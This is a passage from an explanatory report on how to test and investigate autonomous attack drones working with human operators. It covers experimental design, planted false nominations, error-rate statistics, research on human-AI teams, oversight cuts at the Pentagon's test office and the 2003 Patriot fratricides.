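**Boundary search** uses software to vary the inputs to a simulation and find where a small change in conditions causes a large change in performance. For example, the model's score for tanks might stay above 0.9 until the snow is 12 centimetres deep, then drop to 0.4 at 14 centimetres. Live tests in 5 centimetres of snow would reveal little, so testers should fly when it is about 13 centimetres deep. The search can also find isolated failures, such as one camouflage pattern that the model misses in perfect weather.

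Such a search covers only the factors someone has listed. In February 2007, as Wood recounts, six F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they reached the international date line. Part of the code apparently could not handle the jump in time. A search that varied only speed, altitude and weather would not have found that boundary.

**Failure path testing** checks how a system behaves after something has gone wrong. Testers feed the drone impossible coordinates, fill its memory, crash one of its programs or cut its link, and check whether it gives a clear warning and fails safely. They should test timing especially carefully, because if the operator's cancellation arrives just as the countdown ends, two parts of the software may hold conflicting records of whether the attack is on. Testers should automate these checks and repeat them after every update,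 since fixing one part of a program can break error handling in another. Even so, they can't map every failure path in a complicated program, and some faults appear only long after the test.

In **adversarial testing**, people or AI programs play the enemy and try to make the drone fail, to find weaknesses that a real enemy could exploit. Boundary search might show that the model does badly at dusk, but an opponent who knows this will wait until dusk, put tank-shaped covers on tractors and jam the link just as the countdown begins. The result depends on how well the testers imitate the enemy, and the Department of Defense cautions that their assumptions may not match real threats. The number of successful attacks is also a poor estimate of how often the drone will fail in ordinary use, because the testers deliberately chose the worst conditions.

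### An experiment with three arms

These techniques mostly test the machine. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers must measure the machine, the person and the team, because they can't predict how the team will perform from knowledge of its individual members alone.

Suppose each of 100 scenarios requires a choice between attacking and holding back. Working alone, the machine chooses wrongly in 10 and the operator in 20, including 2 that both get wrong. A team that always followed whichever member was right would get 98 right. If the operator always accepts the machine's choice, the team gets 90 right, and if the operator always uses their own choice instead, it gets 80. A cluttered screen that distracts the operator could push the result below 80. Testing the machine and the operator separately can't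 reveal which of these will happen.

An experiment can. All three arms use the same recorded or simulated scenarios:

- **Machine alone.** The software makes its nominations, and testers count each one as an attack.
- **Operator alone.** The operator watches the same video without boxes, labels or scores, and marks targets by hand.
- **Team.** The operator watches the video with the machine's nominations and decides what to attack.

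An operator who has already seen a scenario may remember, for example, that the vehicle in it is a tractor. To avoid this, testers can split the scenarios into two sets. Half the operators work alone on set A and with the machine on set B, and the other half do the reverse. Within each half, some operators should start alone and others with the machine, because practice and tiredness could otherwise distort the comparison.

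Within the scenarios, testers vary four factors.

| Factor | Easier setting | Harder setting | What the harder setting may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | One drone | Six drones | Countdowns that nobody checks |
| Time allowed | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | Approval without looking |
| Link quality | Sharp, immediate video | Blurred video, two seconds late | Misidentification and late cancellation |
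| Deception | None | Inflatable tanks and disguised tractors | Mistakes that machine and operator share |

Four factors with two settings each make 16 combinations. The team should be tested on all of them, because an operator may cope with six drones or a ten-second limit but not both. The machine alone needs fewer runs, because the number of drones on an operator's screen should not affect a recognition model on board a single drone. If the model's results change with the operator's workload, the experiment probably contains a mistake.

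The comparison helps coders fill in the cause field. If operators do well alone on blurred video but badly when they see nominations, the nominations are probably misleading them. If they do equally badly with and without nominations, the video is the more likely cause.

Wojton and colleagues stress that final results can hide problems in the teamwork. A team may succeed even though the machine performed badly, because an operator worked frantically to correct it. With twice as many drones, the same operator might fail. The researchers therefore recommend measuring capability (what the members bring to the task) and interaction (how they work together) as well as performance. For the drone, interaction measures could include how often the operator zoomed in before approving and which countdown they were watching when another ran out.

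### Planting false nominations

A good recognition model makes so few false nominations that a test may not show whether the operator would catch one. If one nomination in 500 is false, an operator who sees 200 in a day will probably see no false ones, and someone who approves everything without looking would have a perfect record. To measure how often operators catch false nominations, testers have to plant some.

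The planted errors should resemble the machine's own. Testers can take them from the machine-alone arm or from a boundary search, using known mistakes such as confusing a certain tractor with a tank. Operators would easily reject a box drawn around an empty field, which would inflate the catch rate. Testers should also delete the boxes from some real tanks to measure errors of omission.

A test with too many planted errors will probably overstate how often operators catch the machine's mistakes. If half the nominations are false, operators soon learn to distrust all of them and inspect each picture closely. In the field, they will look less carefully after hundreds of correct nominations. People who search images are known to miss an item more often when it rarely appears, and here the rare item is the machine's mistake. Too many planted errors may also exaggerate the rate of wrongful rejections,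 because suspicious operators turn down real tanks.

One solution is to give different groups of operators different rates of false nominations. Suppose operators catch 95% of false nominations when half of all nominations are false, 75% when a tenth are, and 60% when one in 50 is. The 60% figure is the best of the three estimates for normal use, and the trend suggests that the true figure may be even lower. Tests with low rates take longer. At one in 50, testers need 5,000 nominations to observe 100 false ones. If a nomination arrives every two minutes, that takes 167 hours, or more than eight hours for each of 20 operators.

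Operators should know that the test may include planted errors, but not when or how many. A regular pattern, such as one error in every batch of 50, would let them predict when the next one is due. The test must also start with a period of ordinary work, because an operator who sees a false nomination in the first five minutes has had no chance to become complacent.

### Too many situations to test

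Testers can't try every combination of conditions a drone might face. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, other vehicles, enemy actions and friendly forces can combine in billions to trillions of ways. Even a crude description of the drone's surroundings, with 12 factors and six settings for each, gives 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, combinations. At 20 minutes a flight, one drone would need about 83,000 years to try them all.

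Testers can choose flights so that every pair of settings, such as deep snow with low sun, occurs at least once. With 12 factors that each have six settings, this takes at least 36 flights, and planning software can usually find a set of fewer than 100. These flights may still miss an error that requires three conditions together, such as deep snow, low sun and white paint. Repeating the same flight 100 times would be worse, since it would show only how much the results vary in one situation.

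Simulation can test far more conditions than live flights because it can run faster than real time. The Department recommends starting with large, cheap batches of simulated tests on single components, such as the camera and the recognition model, and using the results to choose a few realistic, expensive tests. Testers learn the most from live flights whose outcome is in doubt, so conditions in which the model always succeeds or always fails are poor choices.

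The live flights also check the simulation. Suppose the simulated drone recognises 90% of tanks in rain but the real one recognises half. The simulation may have left out the drops that collect on the lens. Engineers should correct it and rerun the earlier batches, since every result for wet weather is now suspect. Adding more simulated flights without correcting the assumption would not fix those results. Simulation can also put operators through a friendly-fire incident safely, but they know that nobody will die, so they may decide differently when lives are at risk.

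### Recording and stopping

For each run, testers should save the scenario, the software version, the mode, the machine's internal logs, what the operator's screen showed and the time of every command. They should also mark which errors they planted, or a later analyst may count those as the model's own. They should keep failed and abandoned runs too. If they discard every flight on which the link broke, they will have no evidence of what the drone does without a link.

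Testers have to set the rule for stopping before the first run. Suppose they agree to stop once the drone makes 20 correct decisions in a row. A drone that is right only 90% of the time has a 12% chance of doing this in its first 20 attempts, but if the testers keep going until it succeeds, it will need about 72 attempts on average. A report that the drone finished with 20 correct decisions in a row would then be true but misleading. A better rule sets the number of runs for each combination of conditions. Testers can still add runs where the results are unclear, provided they decided in advance what would count as unclear. They also need a safety rule for halting live flights immediately, and they have to count the error that triggers it.

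### Immature measures and fewer testers

The Department of Defense says its models and measures for human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Current measures depend on test cases designed for a single use and don't account for people and machines working as partners. Familiar measures such as reaction time may miss much of what matters. *CRUSER's Beyond Human Error*, from a robotics research consortium at the Naval Postgraduate School, calls assessing the safety of autonomous systems an open problem in basic research. Until better measures exist, counts of wrong and missed engagements in each arm of a test are firmer evidence than a score for "team trust" or "cohesion".

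The United States also has fewer people to supervise such tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to cut its civilian and military staff by about half, from 94 to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports a larger fall in authorised civilian posts, from 126 to 30, but many of those posts were already empty.

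*GAO's Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the test office's oversight. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, according to Military Times, although some left for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or the end of testing. Staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare. This is a serious gap for drones that have to work under jamming. GAO identified a risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a confirmed case.

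Outsiders can also see less of the results. On 30 July 2026 the office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This concern has some merit, since a good adversarial test also shows how to defeat the weapon. But researchers have lost a major source for checking official claims about how well weapons work.

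Changes to how the Pentagon buys autonomous weapons may affect testing more than any guidebook. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems expand and which end. Competitions can produce good evidence if the organisers put tractors and friendly tanks among the targets and penalise attacks on them. If they score only hits, a drone that attacks everything could win. Combat is the most realistic test, but it has no comparison group and often no reliable way to establish what the target was.

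The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal that would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests, so the organisation that wants the drones would also judge them. The military services already have their own test teams, so this would not be new, but it would make outside supervision more important just as DOT&E has fewer people to provide it.

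Hegseth has also told approvers of counter-drone weapons to reuse test results from other parts of the military. His memo of 28 September, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids duplication when the system is the same. But a retrained machine-learning model can behave differently in an unchanged aircraft, so approvers should treat a new model version as a material change until tests show otherwise.

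## Counting errors and comparing machine, operator and team

The same test can make a drone look excellent or dangerous, depending on which rate the evaluator calculates. Suppose that in autonomous mode the armoured-vehicle drone comes across 1,000 objects, 100 of them valid targets. It attacks 90 of the targets and 45 other objects. It misses 10 targets and correctly leaves 855 objects alone.

| Rate | Formula | Drone alone |
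|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct restraints) / all objects | 945 / 1,000 = 94.5% |
| Precision | hits / all attacks | 90 / 135 = 67% |
| Recall | hits / all targets | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False alarm rate | wrong engagements / all non-targets | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Catch rate | false nominations rejected / all false nominations | Does not apply without an operator |

Accuracy makes the drone look better than it is because most of the objects are not targets. A drone that never attacked anything would be correct on 900 of the 1,000 objects, an accuracy of 90%, which is only a little lower than this drone's 94.5%.

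The false alarm rate can also mislead. If a developer correctly reports a rate of 5%, a commander may think that 5% of attacks go wrong. The 45 errors are 5% of the 900 non-targets, but 33% of the 135 attacks.

### When targets are rare

The share of objects that are targets is called the base rate. Suppose the drone moves to a quieter sector where only 10 of every 1,000 objects are targets, and its recall and false alarm rate stay the same. On average it will make 9 hits and 49.5 wrong engagements. Its precision drops from 67% to about 15% because the base rate is lower, while its accuracy rises slightly, to almost 95%.

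The ratio of hits to wrong engagements depends on two things:

hits / wrong engagements = (recall / false alarm rate) × (targets / non-targets)

For this drone, recall divided by the false alarm rate is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. In the first sector, 18 × 100/900 gives two hits for each wrong engagement. In the quiet sector, 18 × 10/990 gives 0.18 hits for each wrong engagement, or more than five wrong engagements for each hit. To reach two hits per wrong engagement there, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45% without losing recall.

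Testers usually put far more targets on a range than a drone would find in the field, because otherwise they would wait days to see one. If half the objects on the range are targets, this drone's precision there will be 95%. Instead of quoting that figure for combat, evaluators should measure recall and the false alarm rate on the range, estimate the base rate in the area where the drone will fly, and calculate precision from all three. This method assumes that the non-targets in both places are similar, so a false alarm rate from a desert range is a poor guide to the rate over farmland full of tractors.

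### Adding the operator

Now suppose the same drone works in approval mode, and its operator can only accept or reject nominations. The operator wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones, which leaves 81 hits. The number of wrong engagements depends on the catch rate:

team's wrong engagements = false nominations × (1 − catch rate)

If the operator catches 80% of the 45 false nominations, 9 end in an attack. If the operator is hurried and catches only 20%, 36 do. The table also gives invented results for the operator working alone on the same video, with 80 hits and 45 wrong engagements.

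| | Hits | Missed engagements | Wrong engagements | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90 | 10 | 45 | 67% | 94.5% |
| Operator alone | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64% | 93.5% |
| Team, careful operator | 81 | 19 | 9 | 90% | 97.2% |
| Team, hurried operator | 81 | 19 | 36 | 69% | 94.5% |

The hurried team makes nine fewer wrong engagements than the machine alone but also nine fewer hits, so their accuracy is the same. Whether the team is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong engagement is than a missed target. In the quiet sector, even the careful team would average 8.1 hits and 9.9 wrong engagements, so more than half of its attacks would be wrong.

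Operators' habits change, so a catch rate from the first month of service may be out of date a year later. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all.

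A rejection rate counts good and bad rejections together, so it doesn't measure the catch rate. In the drone example, the careful operator rejects 45 of 135 nominations, or 33%, and the hurried one rejects 18, or 13%. A drop like the radiologists' could mean that operators had almost stopped catching errors, that they had learned to stop rejecting correct nominations, or that the software had improved. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators need to know which of the rejected nominations were false.

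### Errors that machine and operator share

Testing the machine and the operator separately gives only a range for how often both will err. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the same for the reliability of linked software agents. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) instead multiplies the separate error rates for laboratory hazards. If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%, this method predicts that both will miss 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%. The paper notes that the benefit of pairing them depends on their errors being weakly correlated, but multiplying the rates assumes no correlation. With these rates, the share of hazards that both miss could be anything from 0% to 20%.

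In the drone example, the machine misses 10% of tanks and the operator alone misses 20%. If we multiply these rates, we expect both to miss the same 2 tanks in 100. But suppose 80 of the 100 tanks are in the open and 20 are under camouflage nets, where both have trouble seeing them.

| | Tanks | Machine misses | Operator misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 80 | 2 (2.5%) | 6 (7.5%) | 0.15 |
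| Under nets | 20 | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) | 5.6 |
| All | 100 | 10 (10%) | 20 (20%) | 5.75 |

Multiplication is legitimate within each row, if the two look at the tanks separately and nothing else makes some tanks harder than others. Across all the tanks it is wrong by a factor of nearly three. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, express the difference as a covariance, a measure of how far the two error rates rise and fall together:

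P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(operator misses) + covariance

In this case, 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.0375 = 0.0575. The covariance can also be negative. A thermal camera that finds tanks under nets but does badly in the open may help an operator more than a daylight camera with a better average, because the thermal camera succeeds where the operator fails.

The same problem is worse for false nominations. The operator and the machine each attack 5% of non-targets when working alone. Multiplying these rates predicts about two wrong engagements among 900 non-targets, but the careful team made nine. In approval mode, the only non-targets the operator sees are the 45 that the machine wrongly nominated, such as tractors with long pipes on their trailers. Many of these would fool a person too, so testers have to measure the catch rate on the machine's own false nominations.

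*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, cites an older finding that programming teams working separately still make correlated mistakes, and a model that attributes these mistakes to inputs that are hard for everyone. It argues that whether a particular person's mistakes are independent of a particular machine's has to be measured, and that a badly organised review can destroy that independence.

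Adding reviewers will not help if they all depend on the same bad input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated panels of three AI reviewers that decided by two votes. When one fault corrupted what the reviewers observed, the panel's failure rate rose from 0.4% to 99.6%. Showing three operators the same blurred picture could have a similar, though probably weaker, effect.

#### From the trial to the field

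Strigini and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a human reader. In their invented example, which uses realistic rates, 80% of the cancers in a trial are easy to find and 20% are difficult. Readers using the software miss 14.3% of the easy cancers and 60.5% of the difficult ones, or 23.5% overall. If 90% of the cancers in ordinary practice are easy, readers miss 18.9% overall.

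A drone may well face harder cases in the field than in the trial, because an enemy hides its tanks. If 40% of cases were difficult, the same two rates would give an overall miss rate of about 33%.

The example also shows that a better machine may barely improve the team. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases by a factor of ten lowers the team's miss rate in the field only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cases, which are a ninth as common, lowers it to 17.1%. On easy cases, readers miss 14% of cancers when the software marks them and 18% when it doesn't, so the marks make little difference. On difficult cases, they miss 40% with marks and 90% without. Even with perfect software, the team would miss 16.6%, because readers dismiss some of the cancers it marks. Developers of the drone could use the same calculation to choose between improving recognition in the open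 and under nets.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared evidence can also distort the operator's judgement. Suppose one object in ten is a tank, and a long pipe is four times as common on tanks as on other objects. An operator who sees a long pipe should put the chance of a tank at about 31%. The model gives the object a high score because of the same pipe. If the operator treats that score as separate evidence, the pipe is counted twice and the estimate rises to 64%.

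Economists call this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that extra information can worsen the decisions of someone who ignores the overlap, though not those of a perfectly rational person. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) calculate when a more capable AI would make a team less accurate. If a person trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap completely, this can happen once the person has more than half of the AI's evidence.

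The effect may be small. Suppose a person is right 84.1% of the time alone and already has 90% of the AI's evidence. Under their formula, this person would be right 83.7% of the time with an AI that is 59% accurate alone, and 83.1% of the time with one that is 69% accurate alone.

The evidence that people ignore the overlap is mixed. Kong and colleagues analysed 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data were good enough to estimate that weight well, but not to establish how far people ignored the overlap. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did ignore it, and also gave the AI too little weight. On average, the AI's predictions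 did not improve the radiologists' performance.

### Sensitivity and willingness to attack

An operator who starts approving more nominations will make more hits and more wrong engagements without getting better at recognising tanks. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell targets from non-targets, called sensitivity, separately from the willingness to call something a target.

The theory assumes that every object produces some amount of evidence, such as a recognition score. Targets produce more on average, but the two groups overlap, because a tractor with a pipe may look more like a tank than a half-hidden tank does. The observer, human or machine, picks a level of evidence and calls everything above it a target. This level is the criterion. For the recognition model, it is the detection threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups,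 in standard deviations:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve with an average of zero. For the machine alone, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is 2.93.

Moving the threshold changes both error rates but leaves d′ the same. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the machine alone could produce any of these results:

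| Threshold | Hits out of 100 targets | Wrong engagements out of 900 non-targets |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95 | 90 |
| Current | 90 | 45 |
| Slightly higher | 88 | 36 |
| Much higher | 73 | 9 |

These figures help test whether the operator contributes anything. The careful team makes 9 wrong engagements and 81 hits. With the same number of wrong engagements, the machine alone would make only 73 hits, so the careful operator improves discrimination. The hurried team makes 36 wrong engagements and 81 hits. With a slightly higher threshold, the machine alone would make the same number of wrong engagements and 88 hits. On these counts the hurried operator makes the drone worse, though the counts leave out other things an operator may notice, such as a school bus beside the tank.

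The d′ values lead to the same conclusion. The operator alone scores 2.49, the careful team 3.20 and the hurried team 2.63, which is below the machine's 2.93. If the machine and the operator had independent evidence and combined it perfectly, the team would score √(2.93² + 2.49²), or about 3.8. The careful team therefore gets only part of the possible benefit. If the machine and the operator share evidence, the maximum is lower. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* similarly compares teams with models that range from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient.

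Real scores may not follow bell curves. If evaluators save the machine's scores, they can recalculate its hits and false alarms at many thresholds and plot the results without flying again. To do the same for the operator, they need more trials, for example with instructions to be more or less cautious.

Experiments with military personnel suggest that target-recognition aids sometimes change people's criterion more than their sensitivity. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert analysts of radar images. When the recognition software was more reliable, the analysts found more targets but also raised more false alarms. The researchers concluded that the software's reliability had changed the analysts' willingness to report a target, not their ability to find one. The sample was small, but the result is a reason not to judge an aid by its hits alone.

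Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, found something similar with American soldiers in virtual reality. The soldiers judged from an approaching figure's camouflage whether he was a friend or an enemy. When the camouflage was unmixed, they were reluctant to call him an enemy, which the researchers attribute to training against friendly fire. For figures that first appeared 75 metres away, this reluctance disappeared when a simulated AI display estimated the threat. An estimated 33% of "enemy" calls were wrong with a display made of dots, compared with 18% when the soldiers saw only a box around the figure.

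The display made little difference to errors overall, so it seems to have changed which mistakes the soldiers made. But the evidence for the increase is weak, because the analysis covered only 29 soldiers and the ranges of plausible values (6% to 34% without the display, 20% to 47% with it) overlap a good deal.

Other aids do improve detection. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers searched a virtual scene for human targets by day and night. Automatic detection helped the soldiers find more of them, especially when the task was hard.

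Armstrong Laboratory (1995), a US Air Force research centre, wanted measures that would work for both aviators and recognition software, but found classical signal detection methods insufficient for measuring detection of several targets in a changing scene. One difficulty is that a false alarm rate requires a count of non-targets. The 1,000-object example has a known count, but nobody can count the non-targets in an hour of video of fields and hedges. Evaluators can report false alarms per flight hour or per square kilometre instead, but they can't calculate d′ from those figures.

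### How certain the rates are

A catch rate of 80% sounds exact, but it may come from a test in which the operator caught 36 of 45 false nominations. Another 45 would probably give a different result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated tests, would include the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, works well for small samples:

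(p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)) / (1 + k²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and k is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.80 and n = 45, the interval runs from about 66% to 89%. For the 45 false nominations in the example, the observed catch rate means 9 wrong engagements, but rates within the interval would mean between 5 and 15. If the operator had caught all 45, Wilson's formula would give an interval from 92% to 100%, while the simplest textbook formula would give 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty.

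A system that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If a drone makes no wrong engagements in 300 independent trials, the highest error rate r that would produce this result at least 5% of the time is about 1%, found by solving (1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit.

The word "independent" matters a great deal here. Suppose the 300 trials were really 30 flights with 10 trials each. Trials on one flight share the same light, terrain and operator, so ten successes on a sunny morning say less than ten successes on different days. Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size:

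effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With n = 300, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 300 / 5.5, or about 55. The upper bound on the rate of wrong engagements rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

Testers can't estimate ρ from this test, because without any errors they can't see whether errors cluster. They have to take the value from earlier tests that had errors, or report the bound at both extremes. Here the bound would be 1% if the trials on a flight were unrelated and 10% if each flight counted as a single trial. Flying 300 times with one trial per flight would make ρ irrelevant but cost far more.

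Catch rates need the same correction. Suppose the 45 false nominations were split among nine operators, five each. Some people reject far more than others, as happened among the radiologists, so each operator's results will be correlated. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the effective sample is about 20 and the interval widens to roughly 59% to 92%. Adding operators would narrow the interval more than showing extra pictures to the same nine.

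None of these intervals covers conditions that the testers left out. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a railway system that is claimed to detect a person on the tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. Supporting that claim would take about three million independent trials without a miss, and the claim is meaningful only for the environment in which the system is expected to work. Likewise, a drone's 1% bound from summer flights can't be used in snow, however many flights there were.

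When two arms of an experiment use the same scenarios, evaluators should compare the results scenario by scenario. Suppose the machine alone is wrong in 14 of 100 scenarios and the team in 10, with 9 scenarios in which both are wrong. The machine alone then made 5 errors that the team avoided, and the team made 1 that the machine avoided. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven among those 6 scenarios would occur about 22% of the time, so this result does not establish that the team is better.

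### Whether teams beat their better member

In the invented example, the careful team is more accurate than either the machine or the operator alone. Research on real teams suggests this is not the usual result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

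Each difference is given as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Positive values mean the combination performed better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
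| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the team did worse than the better of person or AI alone. A military that tests only operators, with and without the aid, would see the improvement in the first row but miss the loss in the second.

Two experiments in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time illustrate the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people working with the AI only 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people working with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an operator who is worse than the recognition model at telling tanks from tractors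 may also be bad at spotting its mistakes.

These averages are a weak basis for predicting how a drone team will perform. The tasks were civilian, and the participants included doctors, students and online workers, few of whom would have faced anything like a ten-second countdown. The experiments also differed enormously, and about 98% of the variation in their results came from something other than sampling error. Choosing the better of two measured averages after the test slightly favours the baseline, because luck partly determines which average is higher. Many of the experiments used a single measure of accuracy, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents rare but very harmful errors may be worth including even if average performance falls somewhat.

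Later work has qualified this result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed all 74 papers and objected that most experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether each answer was right. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without such feedback they did worse (g = −0.17), but both estimates were compatible with zero.

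The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its output. With explanations and feedback, g was 0.30, again compatible with zero, while with explanations alone it was clearly negative, at −0.31. No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may account for the pattern. If the effect is real, operators will have to learn mainly in training, where instructors know which vehicles were tractors, because operators may never find out what they hit in combat.

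In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) automate their earlier review, using AI agents to find papers, extract the numbers and update the analysis. The results cover 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage, so extraction errors may remain.

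The update covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and excludes simple predictive models. It is therefore better evidence about an analyst who queries a decision-support chatbot than about an operator who checks boxes drawn by a recognition model. It also found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This too is only a correlation, but it may still be useful for the drone. A test could compare two groups of operators. One group would recheck whether each nominated object is a tank, while the other would leave that to the model and look only for friendly markings, signs of surrender and people nearby.

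## Investigating errors after combat use

On a test range, evaluators know which vehicles are tractors because they placed them there. Investigators of an attack in war can use the same coding form, but they have to fill it in from evidence that nobody collected for that purpose, such as craters, wreckage, surviving logs, and the accounts of witnesses who may have reasons to lie.

### Six steps

An investigation can follow this order:

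1. Preserve the logs and the wreckage.
2. Fix the timeline.
3. Establish the mode.
4. Fill in the coding form.
5. Trace the causes back to design and procurement.
6. Mark what is unknown.

Investigators should preserve evidence quickly, because a ground station may overwrite its video within days and a routine update may replace the version of the model that marked the tractor. They should copy every memory chip before switching the device on, and save what the operator's screen displayed as well as what the drone transmitted. They should also compute each copy's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If an analyst used a chatbot, investigators need the question, the documents it searched and the full answer, because the same question may produce a different answer later. They should photograph each piece of wreckage where it fell and log everyone who handles it, so that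 parts from different drones don't get mixed up.

The timeline depends on clocks that may not match. Suppose the operator's console recorded a cancellation at 14:03:08, and the drone's clock put its last chance to abort at 14:03:05. If the clocks matched, the operator was three seconds late. If the console's clock was five seconds ahead of the drone's, the operator cancelled in time and the fault lay in the link or the software. Investigators can work out the difference from an event that both devices recorded. The timeline should start long before take-off, and include the last map update and the day someone chose the mode.

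Investigators should establish the mode by asking what a person could physically have done at each moment. The name of a setting is an unreliable guide to the mode because manufacturers and armies use words like "automatic" and "autonomous" differently.

After filling in the form, investigators ask who could have removed each cause earlier and what those people knew. If an operator overlooked a tiny picture on a screen, for example, they ask about the screen's designer, the testers who accepted it and the official who bought it. They add an earlier decision to the form if a different decision would probably have prevented the error or reduced the harm.

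An empty box on the form could mean that no AI was involved, that nobody checked, or that the logs were destroyed. When coders don't know the answer, they should write "unknown", give the reason, and name the evidence that would settle the question. In the cases below, "established" means that physical evidence, a published official finding or a named expert with first-hand knowledge supports an entry and nothing credible contradicts it. "Suspected" means that the entry relies on unnamed officials, on the account of one side in a war, or on inference.

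### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. About ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and studied the shootdowns for the Army, describes how the Army used the system in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Semi-automatic mode is an approval mode, in which Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, which is a supervised mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in more crowded air, where it is much easier to confuse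 one object with another. Under the first guidance, units were not to use automatic mode, but the Army came to trust it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

The Tornado was coming in to land when a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was flying straight at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew checked for a reply from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio challenge to show that the aircraft is friendly. They got no reply and launched, as their self-defence rules allowed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working.

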